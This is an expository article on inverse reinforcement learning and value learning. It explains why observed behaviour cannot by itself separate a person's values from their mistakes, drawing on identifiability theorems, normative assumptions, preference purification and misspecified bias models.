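If an agent always acts optimally, a constant reward fits whatever it does, because every choice earns the same. Rescaling the reward doesn't change its behaviour either. A person who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 goes to the tea shop every time, and so does one who values tea at 100. The choices of Boltzmann-rational people reveal more if β is known, because these people would choose at random under a constant reward and would hardly ever drink coffee if the reward were multiplied by 100.

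*Potential shaping* changes the reward in a way that makes no difference even to a Boltzmann-rational agent. Each state s is given any number Φ(s), called its potential, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. In the corner world, let the original reward be 1 for going into the tea shop and 0 for everything else, and let the coffee shop have a potential of 10 and the other two states a potential of 0.

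| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| corner to tea shop | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| corner to coffee shop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| staying in the tea shop | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| staying in the coffee shop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

The original reward describes someone with a mild preference for tea. The new one describes someone who badly wants a coffee but dislikes sitting in the coffee shop. Because nobody ever leaves, the dislike adds up to −10 from the next step on. Discounted to −9 at the corner, it exactly cancels the pleasure of the coffee. Going for tea is therefore worth 1 to both people, and going for coffee is worth 0. At β = 1 they both choose tea 73% of the time, so watching them for more mornings can't distinguish them.

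The same cancellation happens on any path through any environment. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next step, which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′). Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and the agent's actions don't affect it. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where all the potentials are equal.

Cao and colleagues prove how large this freedom is for agents with a bonus for randomness, if the reward depends on the state and the action. Choose any numbers v(s) as the values of the states. Then exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

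r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The number λ is now the size of the bonus, so it corresponds to 1/β. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In the corner world, with three states and two actions per state, three of the six numbers remain free. The policy shows how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of that difference comes from immediate reward and how much from expected later reward.

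Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on where an action happens to lead, and this adds another freedom. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9, and an agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same way with either pair. Outcomes that never occur can have any reward whatever. Skalse and Abate call such changes *S′-redistribution*, and prove exactly what is open under each of the three usual decision rules:

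| Decision rule | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What the observer can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | potential shaping and S′-redistribution | how all policies rank in that environment |
| maximum causal entropy | potential shaping and S′-redistribution | how all policies rank in that environment |
| optimal, showing every best action | any change that keeps the same actions best in each state | the best policies, but usually not how the others rank |

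So an agent that makes mistakes of a known form reveals more than a perfect one. The result in the last row also depends on the agent showing every best action. If an optimal agent has several equally good actions and always takes the same one, the observer can't tell whether it was indifferent, and so can't identify even the best policies.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the result for agents with a bonus for randomness and extends it to continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot arm. In a fixed environment, the agent's behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes in situations that the agent reaches with probability zero.

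Even with this ambiguity, a machine will rank every policy as the true reward would if it uses the inferred reward in the same environment and the model of the agent was right. For example, a machine that serves the person on the corner will bring tea whichever of the two rewards it has inferred.

### Why rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another

But one reason for inferring a reward was to know what to do when the road is closed. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of his own field. People's decision rules adapt to the policies they live under, so a pattern that economists find under one policy may disappear under the next. To predict what people will do after the change, economists need to know what those people want.

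Suppose the coffee shop opens a back door that leads to the corner, so customers can now leave. The mild tea lover still goes for tea, but the best plan for the person who wants coffee and dislikes the shop is now a quick visit. If the step out has a reward of −1, like any other step from the coffee shop, the visit is worth 9 − 0.9 = 8.1, while tea is worth 1. A machine that had inferred the second person's reward for the tea lover would now bring coffee to someone who wanted tea, and it could not have detected the mistake from the old behaviour.

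The two people would keep behaving alike only if leaving carried a penalty of exactly 10, as potential shaping requires. But nobody could leave the shop before, so no observation could have revealed the penalty for leaving.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. With the second reward, going for coffee is worth 9 − γ/(1 − γ), which is 0 when γ is 0.9 and about 1.7 when γ is 0.88. At 0.88, the best choice has already switched to coffee. With a potential of 1,000 instead of 10, a drop to 0.899 would be enough to cause the switch.

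Skalse and Abate prove that this sensitivity is general. They define a distance between rewards, from 0 to 1, by removing any difference due to potential shaping or S′-redistribution, putting both rewards on the same scale and measuring what is left. A small distance guarantees small *regret*, the value lost by acting on the wrong one of the two, and a large distance means that regret can be large. For all three decision rules, they prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour include some that are as far apart as this distance allows. The same holds after any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next.

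A reward learned in one environment need not be even roughly right in a very similar one. If the rewards of 11 and −9 are replaced with 1,001 and −999, the average is still 1 when the two outcomes are equally likely. But if the probability of the better outcome falls from 50% to 49%, the average drops to −19. Any fall in that probability, however small, would make the average negative if the two rewards were far enough apart.

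The theorems describe worst cases. They show that behaviour does not rule out the bad rewards, but an algorithm may still avoid them. A prior that favours small rewards, which most people would accept, would make rewards of 1,001 and −999 very improbable. The prediction about the new environment then depends partly on the prior, however, and more data from the old environment will not correct the prior if it is wrong.

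### Learning from several environments

The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh work out how much this can reveal about an optimal agent whose reward depends only on its state. They argue that some of the ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes what the agent does in any environment. Asking which version is the true one is like asking whether a salary is really in dollars or in cents. They call this *representational unidentifiability*. All other ambiguity is *experimental unidentifiability*, where the rewards lead to different behaviour in some environment the observer has not yet tried. Trying more environments can resolve this kind, except that it can never rule out a constant reward, since an agent with one might act in any way and so could always pass for an agent with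 goals.

In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't make the journey longer. The agent's route in this first maze fits both explanations. When the experimenters move the walls, the agent's new route shows that it does value y. In a further maze, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which begins to show how much it values y compared with x.

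An experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first asks the agent to choose between pairs of states. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. The agent then chooses between getting each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the procedure adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 1,000 states and an error of 1%, the whole procedure takes fewer than 30 environments. The gambles put the states on a common scale, so they also measure how strongly the agent prefers one state to another, which the purchase data in Afriat's work could not.

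Real experimenters have less power. Amin and Singh simulate one who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. They try many single mazes with different settings of Ng and Russell's penalty, and even the best combination leaves an error of more than 5 in some square's inferred reward. They then propose choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining rewards as possible, whatever the agent does. They prove that the number of mazes this needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible plan.

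Cao and colleagues have a similar result for agents with a bonus for randomness, whose reward may depend on the action as well as the state. If an observer knows such an agent's policy under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. A rough count suggests why two can be enough. Two environments give 2n(k − 1) numbers, which is at least the n × k unknown rewards whenever there is more than one action. The environments must differ enough that the second set of numbers doesn't just repeat the first. The coffee shop's back door helps because the agent can have the coffee without sitting, which separates what it wants now from what comes later.

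These positive results require limits on what the reward can depend on. If it can vary with the state an action leads to, potential shaping with the same discount factor leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, however the walls and doors are arranged. In the corner example, this is the person for whom leaving the coffee shop has a reward of exactly −10. Amin and Singh exclude this person by attaching rewards to states alone, and Cao and colleagues do so by not letting the reward for a step depend on where it ends. Both restrictions seem reasonable for tea and coffee, but they are assumptions about what the agent can want, much like the assumption in the Dutch experiment that nobody cares which account pays. Observing the agent under a second discount factor would make these assumptions unnecessary, but it is hard to see how to arrange that for a person, because an observer can't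 set how patient someone is.

Because demonstrations are hard to collect, recent work examines which environments to use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. Its example uses two small grids with the same features in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid acquires a reward that works in both, while one taught only in the second is left with a wider set of possible rewards, some of which fail in the first.

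Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of environments. Their method first goes through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the ones that will reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations the method needs for the reward to transfer, and its rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

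All of these methods assume that the agent has the same reward function in every environment. This is true by construction for a simulated agent in a maze, but it is a less safe assumption for people, who may care about features of a situation that the experimenter did not think to describe. For example, an observer who gave apples the same reward in both baskets could explain the two choices of Sen's dinner guest only as indifference.

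## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an assumed decision rule, and even unlimited observation of a person would not reveal the real one. To isolate this problem, Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. For the chess player, the table contains a move for every possible position and what the player would say if asked about the game. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and considers it wide open even for a person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

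With the table, a machine could copy the player perfectly. To play better on the player's behalf, it must distinguish the moves to keep from the moves to improve on. The *error model*, the part of the behavioural model that describes mistakes, provides this distinction, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". The machine should find a better move if the losing move was a slip, but it should also lose if the move was deliberate.

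Standard machine learning techniques cannot supply an error model, because they score models by how well they predict behaviour. Two models that predict the same behaviour but differ on which actions are mistakes get the same score. Simple error models work well enough in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a messy mix of processes shaped by evolution, and he expects that describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is about as hard as describing all of human behaviour.

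### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann state this difficulty as a theorem. Their observer knows the whole policy π and everything about the environment, and so has nothing left to learn by watching. A decision rule p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a decision rule that makes them compatible. The proof takes one line, because the rule can be "follow π, whatever the reward". With that rule, the chess player would make the same moves whether the goal was to win, to lose or to get all the pawns onto white squares.

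Amin and Singh could resolve most of the ambiguity about an optimal agent by moving the walls of its maze. That does not work here, because the policy already includes what the agent would do in every maze. A Bayesian observer has the same problem. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all decision rules, so the observer needs a probability for each rule before the behaviour says anything about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's method gets an answer because it gives the Boltzmann rule all of the probability. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless we add further assumptions.

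To measure how much this ignorance could cost, let Reg(π, R) be the regret of a machine that follows policy π when the person's reward is R, which is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π. Then, for any policy π the machine might choose,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all rewards, and the one on the right is over all rewards and all policies π′. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

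Suppose the machine takes over the chess player's games, against an opponent it can beat or lose to at will. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1 to someone who wants to win, and the reverse to someone who wants to lose, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the machine's average result is v, its regret is 1 − v if the player wants to win and 1 + v if the player wants to lose. These add up to 2, so at least one must be 1 or more. Drawing every game gives a regret of 1 in both cases, so no strategy has a better worst case. The same argument works in general, because every reward function has an opposite.

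This is a worst case. Anyone who thinks most chess players want to win would have the machine play to win and would expect little regret, but that belief has to come from somewhere other than the table. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that Tom Everitt and others had already proved the bound in 2017, for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer thought the paper's important new result was about simplicity.

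### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists also face data that fit countless theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't exclude contrived rules like "follow π, whatever the reward". They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

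Suppose the table describes a player who generally finds good moves but overlooks captures that go backwards, and who loses a game that way. Let us also suppose that the player really did want to win. The true pair is then compatible with the table, but so are four others:

| Decision rule | Reward for | The losing move was | A machine pursuing this reward would |
|---|---|---|---|
| true rule: good play, but overlooks backward captures | winning | a mistake | play to win |
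| true rule reversed | losing | a lucky accident among many mistakes | play to lose |
| indifferent: makes the moves in the table whatever the reward | nothing | a habit | do anything at all |
| greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | making the moves in the table | exactly what the player wanted | copy every move, blunders included |
| anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | avoiding the moves in the table | the worst move available, like all the others | make any other move |

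Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for the move in the table and 0 for any other. A machine that inferred this pair would merely copy the observed behaviour, which is what Christiano wanted to get beyond.

The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest program that produces the player's whole table is a million symbols long. Running a compatible pair's rule on its reward also produces the table and takes only a few more symbols than the pair itself, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million symbols. Given the table, a few lines of code can express "make these moves whatever the reward" or "pay 1 for each of these moves". The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly longer than a million symbols, and no other compatible pair can be shorter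 by more than a small constant.

The true pair (p, R) and its negative (−p, −R) are also about equally complex. Let −p be the rule that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the two programs differ only by two minus signs. Preferring shorter programs therefore gives us little reason to think that the player wanted to win rather than lose.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent pair is still among the simplest, because its rule runs as fast as the policy. Penalising complex rewards doesn't exclude it either, since its reward is zero, which is as simple as a reward can be. Penalising complex rules doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use the indifferent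 pair in some positions and the greedy pair in the rest.

Physics also allows different theories to fit the same evidence. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this from Einstein's theory, but it hardly matters, because an engineer could use either and get the same answers. With preferences, the choice of theory matters a great deal, because a machine acts on the reward and not just on the prediction. A commenter gives the example of a coffee drinker who would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. A machine that reached this conclusion would help the person cut down. With another theory of error, a machine could conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it tend to act as if they do, and that everyone else is making a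 mistake by not trying it.

### Proof and conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann use "reasonable" in two senses, one of which applies to programming languages. A language is reasonable if it takes only a few symbols to convert one pair into another, as in the steps above. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair is extremely long, so that the shortest program is the right one, but they would already need to know the true pair. In ordinary languages the greedy rule is a short loop, so it seems safe to assume that the language is reasonable.

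The choice of language still matters when two pairs have similar lengths. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of length, so a pair ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. Such a prior could strongly favour "wants to win" over "wants to lose", or the reverse, depending on an arbitrary detail such as whether the language has a shorter command for "maximise" or for "minimise".

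A pair is reasonable if it fits human judgements about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against the true pair. Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains information about mistakes. One could use the true pair to compute how much the chess player loses through error in each position, whereas in the degenerate pairs this amount is the same in every position.

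Real human errors take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they offered for goods. This is called *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. Participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a particular way of splitting behaviour into values and mistakes reflects the culture and personality of whoever does the splitting, which the table of behaviour does not contain.

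This makes it plausible that the true pair is complex, but the table of behaviour is complex too. The conjecture would be false if the shortest program for the table derived it from the true pair, much as the shortest record of centuries of planetary positions uses the law of gravity. Nobody has ruled this out. The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regret bound also called an earlier version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the reply convincing. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as an informal conjecture in the version they published in 2018.

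Most of the practical conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. If the true pair were the simplest, its negative and the three degenerate pairs would be almost as simple, and the choice between them would depend on details of the language. Another reviewer objected that IRL methods which penalise complex rewards perform about as well as the people they learn from. That supports using IRL to match experts, but not to correct them.

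### Evidence from brains and evolution

The way a person reaches a decision can sometimes show what it was for, so behaviour is not the only evidence about people. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only with a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her choice. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

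If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half. But this only works if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that. Neurons have no labels, so researchers need a theory of what wishes and beliefs are to decide which patterns of brain activity represent them.

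Even when an agent's algorithm is fully understood, its values can be ambiguous. The agent in *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* presses one button until somebody outside presses a switch, then presses another button, and does nothing else. It may value the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may value the second, in which case the switch frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the same question comes up when a manipulative advertisement persuades someone to buy a product. A machine that assumes the buyer is always rational will infer that the advertisement helped them get something they wanted.

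According to theories of *resource rationality*, many biases are good ways of using limited time and brainpower, at least in the environments our ancestors lived in. The chess player may overlook backward captures because checking every move takes effort and such captures are rare. An observer might use such a theory as independent evidence about which decision rules are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theory would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not. Christiano thinks that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, and few people would want a machine to pursue that for them. Resource rationality can still help to explain a shortcut once we know what the person was trying to do.

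Commenters on *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggest that a few obvious constraints would be enough to identify a person's values. One describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich. Assuming that the commenter preferred this to stabbing themselves rules out the reversed reward and several others. Another proposes looking for a simple reward that the person is good at achieving, but adds that this tends to pick out simple things that are only means to other goals. Armstrong agrees that each assumption removes many candidates, but expects many wrong ones to remain, including some that are simpler than the right one. Neither side formulated and tested a full set of constraints, but both agree that some constraints have to come from outside the data.

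### Normative assumptions

People infer each other's goals all the time, and largely agree. Nearly everyone who watched the chess game would say that the player wanted to win and made a mistake. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement depends on shared *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simplicity and which people did not learn by observation. A normative assumption distinguishes between two pairs that predict exactly the same behaviour, so no behaviour could confirm or refute it.

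Armstrong (2020) suggests in *Learning human preferences* that people get the assumptions they use to infer values from theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others, which works partly by projecting our own. This would explain why inferring values feels easy to us. It also means that agreement between people is weak evidence that they are right, since they may all rely on the same assumptions.

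*Normative assumptions* considers the assumption that people mean it when they express regret. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Under this assumption, we can conclude that they prefer the sword, but not that they are rational. They might be an irrational person who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails to lie. But suppose they can influence which gift they get, and they work to get the sword. The irrational reading now requires a decision rule that is sensible about getting gifts and perverse about discussing them. That rule is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity now favours the natural reading, that they are rational and want the sword.

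The assumption is only sometimes right, however. A chess player who groans after a blunder probably wanted to win, but a parent who loses to a small child on purpose may groan too. Listing all the contexts in which regret is sincere brings back much of the complexity the assumption was meant to avoid.

A follow-up post, also called *Normative assumptions*, argues that rationality is largely a theory about what *shouldn't* matter. It compares three situations in which people change how much they offer a seller: after hearing a random number, after the seller compliments or insults them privately, and after the seller does so in a broadcast to the world. The pattern of behaviour could be the same in all three, but the post classes the response to the number as a bias, the response to the broadcast as perfectly rational, and the response to the private insult as somewhere in between. Choi and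 colleagues made a judgement of this kind when they assumed that nobody has a reason to care which account pays. A commenter adds that someone who trades in circles and steadily loses money could be rational if they enjoy trading. We call such trading a mistake because we don't think people care about trading for its own sake.

*Normative assumptions* treats such judgements as part of the definition of what a person values, since no observation could show them to be false. A commenter objects that this takes for granted that there are no independent facts about value. Someone who believes there are such facts could treat the assumptions as guesses about those facts. In either case, a machine needs to get the assumptions from people.

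We don't know how many examples a system needs to tell preferences from biases. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few are enough, such as that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often fail to think of options they have never seen. From these, the system learns roughly what a preference is, and can then use psychology papers and novels as information about human values, not just as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. The moral preference for purity, for instance, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A system would then sort the examples correctly but make large errors everywhere else. Today's language models can readily explain why anchoring is an error, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario. It is weaker evidence about cases where people disagree, because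 the text the models learn from contains the same disagreements.

A commenter on *Learning human preferences* suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same values and differ only in their biases, any gap between them must be due to bias. This might require fewer assumptions, but the claim that both reflect the same values is itself a normative assumption.

### Models that predict human choices

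Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to lead to good predictions of human behaviour, and wanted to know what would still be missing. Centaur, the model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), is a good test case. Researchers built it by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

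Centaur's simulations include people's mistakes. In the *two-step task*, a participant's first choice usually leads to one of two second stages but sometimes to the other, and only the second stage pays out. A participant who plans ahead takes these odds into account. One who doesn't repeats whichever first choice came before a payout, even if that choice rarely leads to the stage that paid. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) counts this habit as the suboptimal strategy and notes that Centaur reproduces the human pattern, with some simulated participants who mostly plan, some who mostly don't, and some in between.

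We can call the habit a mistake because the experimenters set the payouts and assumed that participants wanted them. Centaur's accuracy is no evidence for that assumption, since it would predict just as well if some participants preferred the simpler strategy for its own sake. Outside the laboratory, nobody sets the payouts, and a machine that used such a model to predict what a person would do next would get a prediction that mixes the person's values with their mistakes.

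*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur specifies no mechanisms and could in principle fit data that did not come from humans. A mechanism could help, as reading Alice's algorithm would, but someone would still have to say which parts of it are goals. A model like Centaur is probably most useful as a rough approximation of Christiano's table. Researchers could change a detail in thousands of simulated choices, see where it affects the choice, and then judge for themselves whether it should.

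### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar dispute about people whose choices depend on seemingly irrelevant details. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug, and could then sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see what could justify the difference. But that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

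A common response is *preference purification*. The economist treats the inconsistency as a mistake and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, estimating how much extra weight the patient gives to losses and how they distort probabilities. The doctor then sets these parameters to the values that standard decision theory prescribes, and picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. In effect, the doctor infers a decision rule and a reward function together, then removes the rule's supposed faults. This helps the patient only if those faults are mistakes, and a patient who dreads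 getting worse more than they hope to get better may simply care more about not getting worse.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses. They find no psychological basis for this agent. They note that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already objected that rational choices need a psychological explanation just as much as irrational ones do.

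Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Nothing guarantees that these facts determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. Removing all of Joe's errors would then leave a person whose choices still depend on the display.

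Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour does not reveal the right way to separate values from mistakes. Infante and colleagues go further and suggest that there may be no hidden preference to find. Christiano also thought it likely that cognitive science would eventually show that the question was not well defined. Infante and colleagues don't claim that this is always so. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, and confusing tariffs lead customers to pay too much, it seems fair to call that a mistake. But price ranks the tariffs objectively, and there is no similar ranking of cake and fruit.

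The paper also criticised Hausman, who had defended purification. After he responded, Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The econ within or the econ above* tries to defend purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. *Procedural* rationality means reasoning well, which suggests a reasoner inside the person. *Structural* rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together. An economist could then purify preferences by making them coherent, without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside the person already holds them. This avoids the dubious psychology, but a student could coherently value the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, so coherence alone is not enough to choose between them.

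## How a wrong model of human error distorts the inferred reward

Behaviour does not reveal a person's decision rule, so an observer has to assume one. No rule simple enough to compute with will fit a real person exactly, and this mismatch is called *misspecification*. Random slips tend to average out over many observations, but a systematic bias pushes the inference in the same direction every time.

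Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the example of someone who passes a doughnut shop on the way to lunch. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the doughnut shop is four minutes away and a vegetarian café is six minutes away on the same street. A doughnut is worth 4 to this person and lunch at the café is worth 6. They discount *hyperbolically*, which means that they divide the value of anything d minutes away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are. With k = 1, the two options look like this:

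| Where the person is | Doughnut | Café lunch |
|---|---|---|
| setting out | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| at the door of the doughnut shop | 4/1 = 4 | 6/3 = 2 |

So they set out for the café and then give in. Under the γᵗ discounting of a Markov decision process, their ranking would not change on the way, because each minute of walking multiplies both values by the same factor.

Suppose this happens five days in a row. The observer assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and doesn't discount, and compares two hypotheses: the café is better by 2, which is true, or doughnuts are better by 2. Each doughnut multiplies the odds in favour of doughnuts by e², about 7.4. After five days the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and more observation makes the observer more confident in it. A machine that used this inference to order the person's lunch in advance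 would order doughnuts, although the person, ordering in advance, would have chosen the café.

In the interview with Filan, Shah explains why the Boltzmann rule fails here. The rule treats mistakes as random, so a repeated mistake fits the true reward only if the same random error happened every time. It is more plausible to the observer that the person wanted the result. Describing the world in more detail doesn't necessarily help. If someone wears a seatbelt but eats a lot of cake, the observer might infer that they want to avoid dying in a violent accident but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

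Calling the doughnut a mistake is a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted values as the person's preferences, which favours what the person wanted when setting out over what they wanted at the door. Köszegi and Rabin's example of the woman in labour shows that the earlier choice doesn't always deserve this priority.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues infer a person's biases along with their values. Each hypothesis specifies how much a person values each place to eat, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their own temptations. A *naive* person expects to go on feeling as they do now, so they walk towards the café past the doughnut shop and give in. A *sophisticated* person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the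 shop. A program calculates how likely each hypothetical person would be to take the observed path, then updates the probabilities of all the hypotheses together.

In one test, the same person eats doughnuts on two walks and takes the longer route to the café on a third. A model without time-inconsistency has to treat the detour as noise, so it infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The full model, which includes time-inconsistency, assigns a 59% probability to a preference for the café, because the person could have taken the detour to avoid temptation and eaten the doughnuts after giving in to it.

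Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split, but the result suggests that many people don't simply assume that what someone chooses most often is what they value most.

In another experiment, participants wrote their own explanations of a single walk. When the person took the long route to the café and passed a noodle shop that was closed, some participants thought the person had wanted noodles and hadn't known the shop was closed. The model's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants', and both rankings put false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time-inconsistency. This is a useful check on the method, but it judges correctness by other people's opinions, and Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority.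 The method also covers only the biases the researchers thought to include.

### Wrong assumptions about options, information and plans

An observer with a perfect theory of temptation could still be wrong about what the person was able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot assumes that they also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

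Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. They gave the person and the robot different lists of possible routes and measured the regret this caused. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot often acted just as well with the wrong list. Average regret was much higher than for the other types when the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's, and the person's list also had routes missing from the robot's. It was 2.06 in that case, with a maximum regret of 24.7, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's routes and some better ones.

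The reason is that the person's choice can then be the worst route on the robot's list. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short, since a long list will usually contain something worse than the person's choice.

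Steinhardt and Evans discuss further errors of this kind in a 2017 post on misspecification. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they enjoy walking. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may seem to want to reset them. Even deciding what counts as an action can require a theory of the mind. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow shows anything about the pilot's values, and watching video of the cockpit won't resolve that question.

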